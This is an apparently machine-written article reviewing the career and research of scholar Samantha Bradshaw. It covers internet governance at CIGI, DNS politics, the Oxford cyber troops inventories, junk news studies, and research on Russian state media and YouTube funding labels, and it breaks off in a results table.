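# Samantha Bradshaw: career and research from the Oxford Internet Institute to American University

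## Background, and internet governance at CIGI

Samantha Bradshaw is a scholar of technology, security and democracy who trained in Canada and at Oxford and now teaches at American University in Washington, D.C. Bradshaw is known mainly for a series of reports from the Oxford Internet Institute that counted the countries whose governments and political parties manipulate social media. Bloomberg and The Washington Post covered the first report in July 2017. Before that work, Bradshaw studied the internet's rules and infrastructure at a Canadian think tank.

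In *internet governance*, states, companies, engineers and civil society together make the rules and technical decisions that keep the internet running. *Disinformation* is false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive; without that intent, it is usually called misinformation. An *influence operation* is a coordinated effort, often by a state and often covert, to sway an audience at home or abroad. These operations often use disinformation, but they can also rely on harassment, or on fake accounts that make an idea look popular.

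### Degrees and posts

- **2012:** BA (joint honours) in political science and legal studies, University of Waterloo, Ontario
- **2013:** MA in global governance, Balsillie School of International Affairs, Waterloo
- **In post in August 2015, start date unknown:** Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), Waterloo
- **2020:** D.Phil. (Oxford's name for a doctorate) in information, communication and the social sciences, Oxford Internet Institute
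- **Until July 2022, start date unknown:** postdoctoral fellow, Stanford University
- **From autumn 2022:** School of International Service, American University

The degree titles come from American University's *Samantha Bradshaw*, and the years of the first two degrees come from *Samantha Bradshaw* on ExpertFile, an online directory of experts. Bradshaw gave the later dates in an interview, APSIA's *Five Questions for Samantha Bradshaw*. None of these pages gives a starting date for CIGI, Oxford or Stanford. The move to Oxford must have happened between August 2015, when a conference programme still listed Bradshaw under CIGI, and July 2017, when newspapers were quoting Bradshaw as an Oxford researcher.

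### CIGI and the Global Commission

CIGI describes itself in *Freedom of Thought* as an independent, non-partisan think tank whose money has come from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, Jim Balsillie. Balsillie also founded the Balsillie School of International Affairs, where Bradshaw earned her master's degree. CIGI runs the school as an equal partner with two local universities, Waterloo and Wilfrid Laurier, according to the school's *Annual Report 2021-22*.

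Bradshaw's student work was about data and who gains power from it. The master's research paper, listed in the University of Waterloo's *MA Global Governance*, examined how information and telecommunication firms acquire power in the global food system. In 2013 Bradshaw, Kyle Harris and Hyla Zeifman wrote a CIGI brief for Canada's privacy commissioner. They asked for clearer limits on how long companies may store personal data, readable terms of service and curbs on resale to third parties. In a 2014 article, Bradshaw discussed how mobile phone and social media data can help spot food shortages or disease outbreaks in poor countries, but warned that without the resources to manage the privacy and security risks, such projects could leave the poorest worse off.

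In January 2014 CIGI and Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, launched the Global Commission on Internet Governance, a two-year inquiry under Carl Bildt, then Sweden's foreign minister. According to a press release, PRWeb's *Twenty-five Distinguished Experts Appointed to Global Commission on Internet Governance’s Research Advisory* (2014), its task was to produce "a comprehensive stand on the future of multi-stakeholder Internet governance". In multi-stakeholder governance, companies, engineers and civil society groups take part in decisions alongside governments.

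That model was under strain. According to Cybil Portal's *Support to Global Commission on Internet Governance (GCIG) Consultations*, some authoritarian states wanted more control over critical internet resources, and revelations about online surveillance had destroyed trust. International talks had stalled, and the internet might break up into networks that no longer fully connected. The Global Commission on Internet Governance had 29 members and a research network under Laura DeNardis, a CIGI senior fellow. It finished in June 2016 with *One Internet*.

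Bradshaw worked on the commission's staff. The Oxford Internet Institute's biography describes Bradshaw as "a key member of a small team facilitating" the commission but does not list the duties. The research papers are better evidence of Bradshaw's contributions.

*The Emergence of Contention in Global Internet Governance*, which Bradshaw wrote with DeNardis, Fen Osler Hampson, Eric Jardine and Mark Raymond, concerns the growth of open conflict in a field that had long seemed a technical matter for engineers. Part of its argument is that distrust spreads from one issue to another. The United States had historically overseen ICANN, the corporation that coordinates internet names and numbers, and other countries had been pressing for a wider arrangement since at least 2003. Surveillance has no direct connection with the management of internet names, but the disclosures about the US National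 Security Agency reduced trust in Washington as a steward of the whole system and strengthened those existing demands. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would hand over its oversight role. The timing fits the argument, but it is hard to say how much the surveillance scandal added to a decade of earlier pressure.

### Computer security teams and the trust problem

Bradshaw was the sole author of another paper in the commission's series, *Combatting Cyber Threats* (2015), about computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). These teams analyse attacks on networks, help to contain them, pass on warnings and train others. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes some national teams that coordinate the response for government, network operators, private firms and the general public, and others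 that serve only some of these groups. A national team is also the official point of contact for its counterparts abroad.

Attacks cross borders easily, so the foreign contacts matter. One country's team may see malicious code days before it reaches the next country, or may be the only body able to act against the servers behind an attack elsewhere. According to the abstract on ExpertFile, teams generally agreed that they should exchange threat information faster and more fully, but complex legal questions and a lack of trust held them back. A team that reports a flaw or a break-in exposes a weakness at home, so it must trust the recipient not to exploit the weakness or let it leak before a repair is ready.

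Bradshaw traced the distrust to four developments:

- **A market in security.** Firms now sell protection and knowledge of software flaws, so a fact that one team might once have given another for nothing has a price.
- **The internet as a domain of power.** If a state treats the network as a place to compete with rivals, other countries have reason to wonder where a warning to its national team will end up.
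- **Growth.** A larger community has more members who have never met.
- **A "cyber regime complex".** The term means a loose set of overlapping institutions and rules with no single authority on top. Governments, companies, engineers and non-governmental organisations all had a part in securing the network, under different obligations.

The political scientist Joseph Nye applied the same idea to cyberspace in the opening chapter of CIGI's *Who Runs the Internet?*, a collection that also reprints the paper on contention. Bradshaw's list is a plausible explanation of failing trust, and it implies that better technical channels for sharing will do little if the teams doubt one another's motives. The list does not show which of the four factors matters most. They grew over the same years, and each reinforces the others.

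### The politics of the domain name system

With DeNardis, who was then a professor at American University and a CIGI fellow, Bradshaw studied a more technical layer of the internet, the domain name system (DNS). The DNS translates names such as google.com into the numerical IP addresses that computers need. If a user's device has no recent copy of an address, it asks a root server for the operator of .com, then asks that operator for Google's server, which provides the address. The root zone file, at the top of this hierarchy, is the master record of all the endings such as .com and .ca.

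*The Politicisation of the Internet's Domain Name System* was a 2015 conference paper by Bradshaw and DeNardis that became a journal article. They argued that the administration of the domain name system, part of which US officials had called "clerical", is political in two ways.

Some of the politics comes from the design of internet names and numbers. Domain names contain words, so somebody has to decide which words are acceptable. When a company proposed .xxx for pornography, the US Commerce Department asked ICANN for a delay after nearly 6,000 letters from worried citizens, but ICANN eventually approved it. Saudi Arabia objected to .gay. Each domain name must also be unique worldwide, so although United Airlines, United Van Lines and Manchester United can all use "United" in their trademarks, only one of them could have united.com. The older addressing standard allows only about 4.3 billion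 numbers, which raises the question of how to distribute them fairly.

The rest comes from outsiders who use the system for purposes unrelated to finding addresses. Bradshaw and DeNardis described four techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name seizure | Authorities order the operator of an ending such as .com to delete a name or redirect its visitors | In 2012 US Homeland Security seized bodog.com, a gambling site with a Canadian registration, through Verisign, the American operator of .com |
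| Local redirection | A government makes internet providers on its territory ignore the true record | Turkey blocked Twitter and YouTube in March 2014 |
| Injection | An intruder slips a false answer into the lookup | China's national filtering system, the "Great Firewall", censors sites this way |
| Alternate root | A group or state runs its own top-level directory outside ICANN's | North Korea and Iran built private national networks |

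They object to these methods partly on free expression grounds, because blocking a name takes down lawful pages along with unlawful ones. They also object on technical grounds. An extension called DNSSEC attaches a cryptographic signature to each record so that a device can check whether an answer is genuine. When a provider returns a false address on a government's orders, the check fails just as it would for a criminal's forgery, and DNSSEC provides no way to distinguish the two. Two American anti-piracy bills of 2011 would have required such redirection, and so would have conflicted with DNSSEC.

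False records can also spread to other countries. In 2010 a provider outside China mistakenly copied records from Chinese servers, other providers then copied them, and some users in the United States lost access to popular social media sites.

The two scholars conceded that separate naming systems have good uses, such as protecting a company's sensitive data, but they worried more that enough local exceptions would end the single, consistent name space on which a global internet depends. They drew on governance bodies' documents and reported incidents. These sources are enough to establish that governments and companies do these things and to explain the damage, but they do not measure how often this happens or how close the system is to breaking up.

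Bradshaw and DeNardis returned to the subject after Bradshaw moved to Oxford. The Internet Governance Lab's *Dr. Laura DeNardis and Ms. Samantha Bradshaw Publish New Paper on DNS* announced their article on privacy. The DNS raises privacy problems at a lower level than the personal data and content that people mostly associate with them. Devices had almost always sent their DNS lookups unencrypted, so anyone able to observe them could learn which sites a person visited.

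### The later relation with CIGI

Biographies tend to conflate Bradshaw's two separate ties to CIGI. The first was a staff post, which came before the doctorate and ended with the move to Oxford. Bradshaw later became a CIGI research fellow, a title listed in the University of Pennsylvania's *Lightning Scholar Samantha Bradshaw*, a biography for the academic year 2024–25. The fellowship's starting date is unknown, but a contributors' list in CIGI's *Next-Generation Technology and Electoral Democracy*, from the Stanford years, suggests that it came afterwards, because it lists Jardine as a CIGI fellow and Bradshaw only by the Stanford title. The Journal of International Affairs' *Samantha Bradshaw* also lists a senior fellowship, held while at Oxford, at the Canadian International Council, a separate organisation with a similar name.

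Bradshaw's writing for CIGI after her staff post is about social media. She had touched on governments' use of it in a short 2015 piece on "digital diplomacy", the open use of online platforms to promote a country's values and policies. *Influence Operations and Disinformation on Social Media*, her essay for CIGI's collection on modern conflict and artificial intelligence, is about the covert counterpart. It begins with the COVID-19 pandemic and then goes back to a Cold War case, in which Soviet operatives planted "evidence" abroad that AIDS came from an American weapons experiment. The story took hold partly because it exploited an existing grievance over the US government's slow response to an epidemic that fell hardest on gay men and people of colour.

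What has changed since, in Bradshaw's account, is the medium. Older campaigns were slow and expensive and had little data to work with. Social media removes those limits through four features:

- **Aggregation.** Platforms collect detailed records of their users' behaviour, which lets a foreign advertiser aim one message at likely supporters and another at people it hopes will stay at home on election day.
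- **Algorithms.** Automated ranking decides what each user sees, and may favour material that spreads well over material that is true.
- **Anonymity.** A hidden identity lets a state employee pose as an ordinary citizen, or threaten a journalist without consequence.
- **Automation.** Software-run accounts, or bots, can like and repost in such numbers that a marginal idea appears popular.

Bradshaw used this argument to criticize the usual remedies. Fact-checks, warning labels and laws that require platforms to remove harmful posts all deal with one item at a time, a "game of whack-a-mole", and don't change the design that makes such items spread. The DNS paper similarly located power in technical arrangements that users rarely see. The essay has limits as evidence. It uses other people's research to show what the four features make possible, often in conditional language ("might", "could").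 How much foreign campaigns change beliefs or votes is a separate question. Even in the AIDS case, where later surveys found that many people still held conspiracy beliefs, the effect of the Soviet campaign is hard to separate from suspicion that the government had earned through its own actions. Bradshaw also asks what will happen when political bots can converse as well as chatbots, citing Alexa and Siri as examples.

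Bradshaw and Vaillancourt (2024) again target platform design in *Freedom of Thought, Social Media and the Teen Brain*, a policy brief that CIGI published in February 2024 as the ninth in its series on freedom of thought. Tracy Vaillancourt is a researcher at the University of Ottawa and president of the International Society for Research on Aggression. The tenth brief, *Digital Media Literacy as a Precondition for Engaged Digital Citizenship* by Brisson-Boivin and Johnson (2024), has the same CIGI project title.

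Debate about young people's rights online had mostly concerned privacy and free expression. Bradshaw and Vaillancourt turned to an older right, freedom of thought. International human rights law protects this right, including what lawyers call the *forum internum*, the inner space in which a person forms ideas before voicing them. Adolescents are especially open to social pressure and comparison because their brains are still developing. A platform that earns money from attention will keep recommending the kinds of videos a teenager has already watched, including harmful ones. Bradshaw and Vaillancourt argue that at some point this becomes undue interference with the teenager's mind.

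That point is hard to locate, since parents, schools and advertisers also shape what teenagers think. The factual case is also open to dispute, because the brief cites concern over depression, anxiety and eating disorders, which is weaker than proof that the platforms cause them. Bradshaw and Vaillancourt made moderate recommendations, advising against outright bans on the technology and asking for restrictions on exploitative design features and money for media literacy teaching.

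## Oxford: computational propaganda and the cyber troops inventories

At Oxford, Bradshaw shifted her research from the internet's rules and infrastructure to how governments and political parties manipulate people online. She joined the Computational Propaganda Project, a research group under Philip Howard, a professor of sociology who also became director of the Oxford Internet Institute. *Computational propaganda* is the use of algorithms, automation and large data sets to shape public opinion. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the project aimed to study how political actors around the world use bots and other automation.

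The European Research Council gave the project €1,980,112 for 2015 to 2020, with Howard as principal investigator. The figure comes from *Addressing the Harms of Computational Propaganda on Society*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's national assessment of research.

Bradshaw worked as a research assistant on the project while studying for her doctorate. Her biographies give the subject of her thesis but not its title. According to the author's note in Bradshaw and Howard's *The Global Disinformation Order* (2019), the thesis examined the people who produce disinformation and how artificial intelligence, automation and data analysis help or limit its spread. Her publications from those years cover the same two subjects. Some are inventories of the organisations behind disinformation campaigns, and others study how dubious news spreads through Twitter and Google.

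### Who counts as a cyber troop

In the first inventory, *Troops, Trolls and Troublemakers*, Bradshaw and Howard (2017) defined *cyber troops* as government, military or political party teams whose job is to manipulate public opinion through social media. They excluded hackers who did not try to shape opinion, and countries where they saw suspicious activity but could not trace an organiser. In later editions, lone activists and online subcultures counted only if they formally coordinated with a government or party.

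The techniques varied widely. Saudi teams flooded trending hashtags with unrelated tweets to break up criticism. In Turkey, ringleaders posted a screenshot of an opponent's account so that others could attack it. Polish operators sent selected bloggers and journalists messages meant to convince them that their own followers held certain views. Some teams reported a critic's posts in large numbers so that a platform's automated systems would remove them before a human moderator looked.

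In the 2017 sample, every authoritarian regime ran campaigns against its own population, and only a few also targeted foreigners. Almost every democracy ran campaigns aimed at foreign publics, while its political parties targeted voters at home.

### How the researchers built the inventory

The 2019 edition had four steps:

1. The researchers searched a news database, LexisNexis, and three search engines for combinations of words such as "bot", "troll", "psyops" and "sock puppet" (a false online identity). They scored every article for credibility. Major news organisations got a one, and smaller outlets and expert blogs got a two. Content farms and hyper-partisan blogs got a three, and the researchers threw those articles out. They coded details from the rest in a spreadsheet.
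2. Research assistants looked for further evidence in government reports, academic studies and papers from think tanks and civil society groups.
3. The assistants wrote up the material as short case studies, which they completed for 84% of the countries.
4. Outside experts on each country checked the facts, suggested sources in other languages and commented on how reliable the data were.

This is a sensible way to study secret campaigns, because there is no public register of troll teams and researchers can rarely tell from tweets alone who paid for them. But the inventory includes a campaign only if somebody has already exposed it in a language that the researchers or their partners can read. In 2019 the researchers relied on English-language reporting alone for 21 countries, including China, Turkey and Vietnam. A country with an active press may therefore look worse than one where journalists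 cannot investigate the government.

The evidence also grew between editions. In 2017 the team found 104 news stories and kept 83, about three for each country. By the last edition, the background file, Bradshaw, Campbell-Smith and colleagues' *Country Case Studies* (2021), held more than 1,300 sources. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes academic and think-tank papers, but they suggest the team was searching much harder.

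### Why the number kept rising

Bradshaw and Howard published the 2018 edition as *Challenging Truth and Trust*. Hannah Bailey joined them for the last edition, *Industrialized Disinformation* (2021), which covers 2020.

| Edition | Published | Countries with cyber troops | Countries where private firms ran campaigns | Languages of the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | July 2017 | 28 | 9 | English |
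| 2018 | July 2018 | 48 | 21 | 10 |
| 2019 | September 2019 | 70 | 25 | 12, plus BBC translations |
| 2020 | January 2021 | 81 | 48 | 8, plus BBC translations |

The 2019 edition prominently reports a 150% increase in the number of countries using organised manipulation, from 28 to 70. In the text, Bradshaw and Howard attributed only part of this increase to governments and parties that had newly adopted the practice. They explained that journalists, academics and activists had also become better at recognising campaigns, that the team had improved its search terms, and that many of the countries turned out to have shown signs of organised manipulation for a decade.

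The 2018 edition supports this explanation, because most of the countries it added were older cases that the first search had missed. Bradshaw and Howard listed the year of the first report for each country, and for 13 of the 20 new countries it was 2016 or earlier, before the first inventory came out. Austria's first report dated from 2005, Nigeria's from 2007 and Malaysia's from 2008.

The total could also hardly fall. No country left the list in any of the four editions. In 2019 the researchers marked the teams in Ecuador, South Korea and Taiwan as no longer active, but still counted all three countries in the totals of 70 and 81. Of the 11 countries added in the last edition, six (Ghana, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Oman and Yemen) were among the eight for which BBC Monitoring, the broadcaster's media-tracking service, had supplied translations. The team may have asked for the translations because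 it already suspected those countries, but the overlap again suggests that the count depends on where people look.

In 2019 the team found government agencies at work in 44 countries and parties or politicians in 45, with many countries in both groups. In the 2020 edition the figures were 62 and 61. Some of the rise from 44 to 62 comes from a wider definition, because Bradshaw and colleagues had begun to count state-funded media as government agencies. One of their examples is Belarus, where the government controls more than 600 news outlets.

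The University of Oxford's *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem* (2021), which publicised the last edition, announced evidence of manipulation in every one of the 81 countries "surveyed". This made the figure sound stronger than it was. The researchers listed a country only if they had found evidence there, so the figure doesn't mean that they chose 81 countries and found manipulation in all of them. The inventories are good support for the claim that organised manipulation had happened in at least 81 countries by 2020, but they can't be used to measure how fast it spread.

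### Hard cases

Some entries stretch the ordinary meaning of "troops". The 2019 inventory counted politicians who had amassed fake followers, among them Mitt Romney in the United States, Tony Abbott in Australia and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Fake followers mislead by making a candidate look more popular, but they require no team of trolls, and it can be hard to prove who acquired them. In the headline of the article behind the Romney case, the Guardian wrote only that fake accounts "may be" driving up his follower count.

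Bradshaw and Howard also counted Britain's Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group (JTRIG), a unit of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. JTRIG set up Facebook groups and made YouTube videos intended to "discredit, promote distrust, dissuade, deter, delay [and] disrupt". This is plainly an organised state effort to manipulate opinion, so it fits the definition better than Romney's followers do, but its defenders would say that a democracy may use such methods against criminals or foreign enemies. Bradshaw and Howard hoped that including JTRIG, along with a fake social network that the US development agency USAID created in Cuba, would start a debate about which uses are acceptable.

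The Czech Republic's inclusion is harder to justify. In the 2017 edition, Bradshaw and Howard described Czech comments on social media that were neither positive nor negative and only checked facts. If a government team that corrects false claims counts as a cyber troop, the term covers some teams that respond to disinformation as well as those that spread it.

The researchers partly dealt with these differences by rating each country's capacity. In 2019 they rated 12 countries as minimal, 20 as low, 26 as medium and 12 as high. The minimal group includes countries where only one or two politicians had experimented with the tools. Argentina, in that group, had 30 to 40 people at work, while estimates for China, in the high group, ranged from 300,000 to 2 million. The headline total counts each country once, regardless of its capacity.

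### Counting campaigns and measuring persuasion

The political scientist Helen Margetts observed in *Rethinking Democracy with Social Media* that people blame social media for almost everything that is wrong with democracy, and computational propaganda is one of the things they blame it for. The inventories cannot establish whether that blame is deserved. If a ministry hired 400 people to post under false names, that would be enough to include the country. To find out whether the posts changed anybody's mind, a researcher would also need to know who saw them, what those people believed beforehand, and how the views of similar people who had not seen them changed over the same period. News reports about troll teams seldom contain this information.

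Bradshaw and colleagues reported that governments and parties had spent almost $60 million on private manipulation firms since 2009, and suspected that the real sum was much higher. They also reported that Facebook and Twitter had removed more than 317,000 accounts and pages between January 2019 and November 2020. These figures measure effort and enforcement but not the campaigns' effects, since a government may well buy a campaign that nobody notices.

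Other members of the project measured some of the traffic in Europe and found less than the inventories might suggest. Lisa-Maria Neudert, Howard and Bence Kollanyi studied "amplifier accounts", which boost the circulation of political messages. According to the University of Oxford's summary of their work, these accounts produced 7.4% of political traffic in Germany, between 4.6% and 11.4% in France and 16.5% in the UK. The university describes these levels as low to moderate and suggests that they had limited effects on what people shared. The figures measure circulation, which is closer to influence than a count of teams is, but they don't show whether the messages changed what people believed.

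Online campaigns can also succeed, and do harm, without persuading anyone. In Azerbaijan, pro-government youth groups posted abuse at critics. Bradshaw and Howard cite a 2012 study by Pearce and Kendzior, which found that such trolling discouraged ordinary users from supporting protest or discussing politics online. The 2019 edition found state-sponsored trolling in 47 of the 70 countries. The count probably matters most for this activity, because a threat to a journalist does harm even if the public never sees it.

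### Junk news on Twitter

Bradshaw's second line of work at Oxford began with the kinds of news Americans were sharing on social media. For *Sourcing and Automation of Political News and Information over Social Media*, Bradshaw, Howard and colleagues (2019) collected 21.8 million tweets from the 2016 US presidential campaign and the State of the Union address in January 2018. They avoided the phrase "fake news", which politicians had taken over and people used for everything from satire to made-up stories.

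Their own term was *junk news*: sources that deliberately publish misleading, deceptive or incorrect information presented as real news. They judged whole websites, 710 sources in all, and called a site junk if it met at least three of five criteria:

- **Professionalism:** the site hides its authors, editors or owners and does not correct mistakes.
- **Style:** it uses emotional language, personal attacks and misleading headlines.
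- **Credibility:** it relies on false information or conspiracy theories.
- **Bias:** it is heavily slanted and presents opinion as news.
- **Counterfeit:** it copies the look of an established news organisation, as the "Denver Guardian" did with The Denver Post.

Coders judged style by reading at least five stories from a site's front page, and the site failed if three of the five used propaganda techniques. Fox News and the Huffington Post both showed bias, but they avoided the label because they generally met the other standards, unlike Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left.

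In 2016, users shared junk news and professional news in roughly equal amounts, but the balance had improved by the 2018 address. Amplifier accounts produced a consistently higher share of political traffic during the election than around the speech, when their contribution was marginal. Parties, government bodies and policy experts, which political scientists usually treat as central, accounted for only a small part of what people shared in either period.

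This approach doesn't require anyone to fact-check millions of links. But every link to a junk site counts as junk, even if the story is accurate, and a false story from a professional newspaper counts as professional news. A site can also qualify as junk on style, bias and counterfeit design alone, without any finding that it published something false, although the definition refers to deliberate deception. The researchers acknowledged that assessing style and bias requires judgement, calling both "highly complex and context dependent".

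The apparent improvement is also difficult to interpret. Some of the change may come from the platforms' efforts after 2016, and some from the choice of event, since a long, bitter election campaign and a single presidential speech attract different people and different material. People may also have shared links to mock them, or without reading them.

### Junk news in Google's results

People also find junk news through search engines, which had received less attention than Facebook's advertisements. In *Disinformation optimised*, Bradshaw (2019) followed 29 junk news sites from January 2016 to March 2019. She wrote the article alone, with a doctoral fellowship from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

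A website can climb Google's results by buying an advertisement that appears when someone searches for a chosen word. It can also use search engine optimisation (SEO), which means arranging its words and pages so that Google's algorithm ranks it higher without payment. Rank matters because most people never look past the first ten results.

Bradshaw found that the junk sites owed their visibility mainly to SEO. The searches that worked best for them were for a site's own name, such as "breitbart.com", or for unusual phrases, such as "Obama illegal alien". Few reputable pages contain such phrases, so junk sites that use them face little competition. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, whose work Bradshaw used here, call these gaps *data voids*. Sites with more clicks had a higher estimated value, and the most profitable periods came around the 2016 and 2018 US elections.

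Name searches are weak evidence that Google misled people, since someone who types "breitbart.com" already wants Breitbart. Data voids are more worrying, because the person searching may not know that the phrase comes from partisans. Data voids are also rare. Bradshaw cites a study of searches for congressional candidates in the 26 weeks before the 2016 election, in which only 1.5% of Google's recommended links led to sites that the fact-checker PolitiFact had flagged as fake news.

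In August 2017 the visibility of the junk sites dropped abruptly, after Google announced changes to its algorithm and other measures against junk news. Bradshaw concluded that Google can reduce the reach of such sites and has done so. The timing makes this likely but does not quite prove it, because Google makes hundreds of changes a year and does not disclose exactly how it ranks pages.

Two months earlier, Bradshaw, Stacie Hoffmann and Emily Taylor had published a less encouraging report from the Oxford Technology and Elections Commission (OxTEC). *The Market of Disinformation* (2019) examined whether the platforms had made the changes they promised and whether those changes had reduced disinformation. The platforms had made more than 125 announcements about regulating themselves, but many of the measures had failed to stop disinformation from spreading, according to the Oxford Internet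 Institute. The two findings are compatible, because Google could lower a few dozen known sites in its rankings while new ones, or the same material on other platforms, continued to reach people.

### Influence on policy

The Oxford Internet Institute's *The market of disinformation* (2019) was also Bradshaw's most direct policy work at Oxford. According to its catalogue description, it contains recommendations for the UK Electoral Commission. A year earlier, Taylor, Bradshaw and Hoffmann had written a paper for NATO's strategic communications centre that catalogued what three platforms had done about disinformation between November 2016 and September 2018. OXIL, a research group, lists the paper among its publications.

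Most of the project's influence on governments came through Howard. The University of Oxford credits him with private meetings between officials and technology companies, and with testimony at a European hearing in February 2018 and before the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that August. The project team also gave evidence to a House of Commons inquiry on disinformation, and a British government white paper on online harms in April 2019 drew on its research. The university's account is not neutral, because it was written to demonstrate impact and some of its praise comes from letters by officials who had worked with Howard, but the Senate testimony and the white paper are on the public record. The account lists Bradshaw as first author of the junk news study, one of six publications the university cited as the research behind the policy work.

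In December 2018, Howard and the analytics firm Graphika published the team's best-known contribution in Washington, an analysis of Russia's Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind a large campaign on American social media. They used data that the platforms had given to the Senate committee. Bradshaw was not a co-author, and her own article on search engines cites the analysis as the work of Howard, Ganesh, Liotsiou, Kelly and François.

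## Stanford: state-backed media, platform labels and gendered disinformation

The Oxford inventories recorded which governments and parties ran manipulation campaigns. At Stanford, Bradshaw turned to the campaigns' content and targets, and to how platforms responded. According to Stanford PACS's *PACS Postdoctoral Scholars Announced* (2020), the postdoctoral post began in the 2020–21 academic year as a joint appointment at the Digital Civil Society Lab and the Stanford Internet Observatory.

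The lab helped non-profit organisations use digital data safely. Its leaders announced in Stanford PACS's *Updates from the Digital Civil Society Lab* (2024) that it would close in June 2025. The Observatory studied abuse of social media, including rumours about elections and the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021–22 Bradshaw was also a fellow of the Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), where researchers study those subjects and whether efforts to promote democracy work. Bradshaw was also affiliated with the Program on Democracy and the Internet, which examines the power of large platforms and possible remedies. CDDRL's *Introducing Our 2021-22 Pre and Postdoctoral Fellows* lists Bradshaw's Oxford thesis, *The Social Media Challenge for Democracy*, and a planned book on the digital suppression of activists, journalists and minorities.

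Bradshaw's tie to the Observatory ended before she left Stanford. Conservative groups later sued the Observatory three times, alleging that its researchers had colluded with the federal government to censor speech, and a Republican-led House committee subpoenaed documents. In June 2024 Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the founding director, Alex Stamos, had left, that Stanford had not renewed the contract of the research director, Renée DiResta, and that the lab would stop studying elections. Stamos and DiResta said in a statement carried by NPR (2024) that the attacks on their research had "no merit". Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Observatory. The Stanford Internet Observatory said that its work on child safety would continue under a new faculty director, along with some research on misinformation around the 2024 election, but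 that its founding grants would soon run out.

### Tweets about feminism

Bradshaw's first Stanford project concerned gender and disinformation. Bradshaw and Amélie Henle, then at Oxford, had submitted an article on the subject to a journal five days before Stanford announced Bradshaw's appointment. In *The Gender Dimensions of Foreign Influence Operations*, Bradshaw and Henle (2021) analysed 7,506 English-language tweets from accounts that Twitter had removed and attributed to Iran, Venezuela and two Russian bodies, the Internet Research Agency (IRA) and the GRU, the military intelligence service.

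They searched Twitter's published data for five hashtags, such as #feminism and #womensrights, and then added six that often appeared alongside them, including #MeToo and #FeminismIsCancer. They read 1,500 tweets to work out the main types of message and sorted the rest into those types. The coders' agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

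Each state had its own approach. More than 64% of the IRA's tweets were hostile to feminism or feminists, and fewer than 20% were supportive. Over half of the Venezuelan tweets were tabloid-style sensationalism. By contrast, more than 20% of the Iranian tweets expressed solidarity with the 2017 Women's March or #MeToo, which suited Iran's opposition to Donald Trump. Another 29% used popular hashtags to spread unrelated messages, such as news of Saudi air strikes in Yemen.

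Bradshaw and Henle focus most on how Russian IRA and GRU accounts repeated feminists' own criticisms of their movement. These criticisms were that it is too white, too liberal or too wealthy to represent all women. Bradshaw and Henle think the purpose was to weaken the shared identity that people need to organise. They contrasted this tactic with messages that set men's rights against women's, which made up only 6% of the Russian tweets. But their counts don't support the contrast, because the Russian accounts posted fewer tweets with the internal criticisms (196) than tweets that set the sexes against each other (247). Both were much rarer than plain attacks on the movement (941).

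Hillary Clinton was the target of more than 90% of the attacks on politicians. The GRU also attacked Linda Sarsour, an organiser of the Women's March, by claiming that she was secretly a jihadist. The IRA's favourite celebrity target was Madonna. Most attacks on individuals were indirect, in that the accounts rarely tagged the women they attacked. Bradshaw and Henle suggested that this might be because a government can back up threats with arrests or violence more easily at home than abroad, or because harassment took place in private messages, which the data left out.

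The sample somewhat exaggerates the hostility, since three of the six added hashtags were anti-feminist slogans. It also makes up only about 0.2% of the 3.9 million English tweets in Twitter's data. Ten accounts, nine of them Russian, wrote more than a third of the sample. Because Twitter did not disclose how many real people saw the tweets, Bradshaw and Henle could not test their concluding claim that such operations harm gender equality and discourage women from campaigning.

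### The Siegel fellowship

In 2021–22 Bradshaw also held a fellowship from the Siegel Family Endowment, hosted by Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society. The endowment's profile describes almost the same project as Stanford's 2020 announcement, a study of how harassment and misogyny suppress women's participation in politics online. The profile outlines the planned research but doesn't report any findings.

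The tweet study documents abuse by foreign accounts but has no evidence from the targeted women on whether they post less or give up political work. Bradshaw and Henle cited interviews and similar testimony in which victims described such changes. This testimony makes it credible that abuse has these effects but doesn't show how common they are. Bradshaw later returned to the subject in work on identity-based disinformation at American University.

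### Russian media and Black Lives Matter

Unlike fake accounts, which hide their connection to a state, state-backed broadcasters such as Russia's RT work in the open, although their audiences may not know who pays for them. In *Playing Both Sides*, Bradshaw, DiResta and Miller (2022) examined how six Russian-linked outlets covered the Black Lives Matter protests in the United States in the summer of 2020. They used qualitative content analysis, reading a sample of 2,014 Facebook posts and classifying how the posts presented the movement.

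The older outlets, RT and Sputnik, mostly portrayed the protesters as violent or focused on American hypocrisy about racial justice. The newer ones, In The NOW, Soapbox and Redfish, supported the movement with clickbait-style videos about racism in America. Footage from the sixth outlet, Ruptly, appeared in both kinds of coverage.

This matches a tactic that researchers had already found among covert Russian accounts, which posed as Americans on opposite sides of a dispute. A common strategy could explain this, or each outlet may have posted what its own audience would click on, as commercial media also do. It isn't possible to tell which is right from the posts in *Playing Both Sides*. In either case, someone who followed only In The NOW would have seen little that looked like the Russian propaganda familiar from RT, so a label naming the funder might be most useful for an outlet like that.

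### Did YouTube's labels change the audience's reaction?

YouTube was the first platform to try such labels. On 2 February 2018 it began placing a notice below videos from broadcasters with government or public funding, at first only for viewers in the United States. In *Look Who's Watching*, Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini (2023) compared reactions before and after that date. They had posted an early version in 2021, while Bradshaw was at Stanford.

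They chose five channels and took videos uploaded in the three days before the change and the three days after. They left out 2 February because YouTube had not said what time the notices appeared. For each channel and day they selected the three videos with the most comments, 88 in all, and collected 8,071 comments posted by the end of the month. Three coders marked the comments as supportive, critical or neutral towards the channel or the ideas in the video. All three coded the same quarter of the comments, with an agreement of 0.87.

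| Channel | Country | Comments | Critical before | Critical after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jazeera English | Qatar | 1,584 | 34.6% | 25.4% | Yes |
| CGTN | China | 230 | 25.7% | 28.0% | No |
| RT | Russia | 4,853 | 19.6% | 16.1% | Yes |
| TRT World | Turkey | 438 | 27.9% | 44.8% | Yes |
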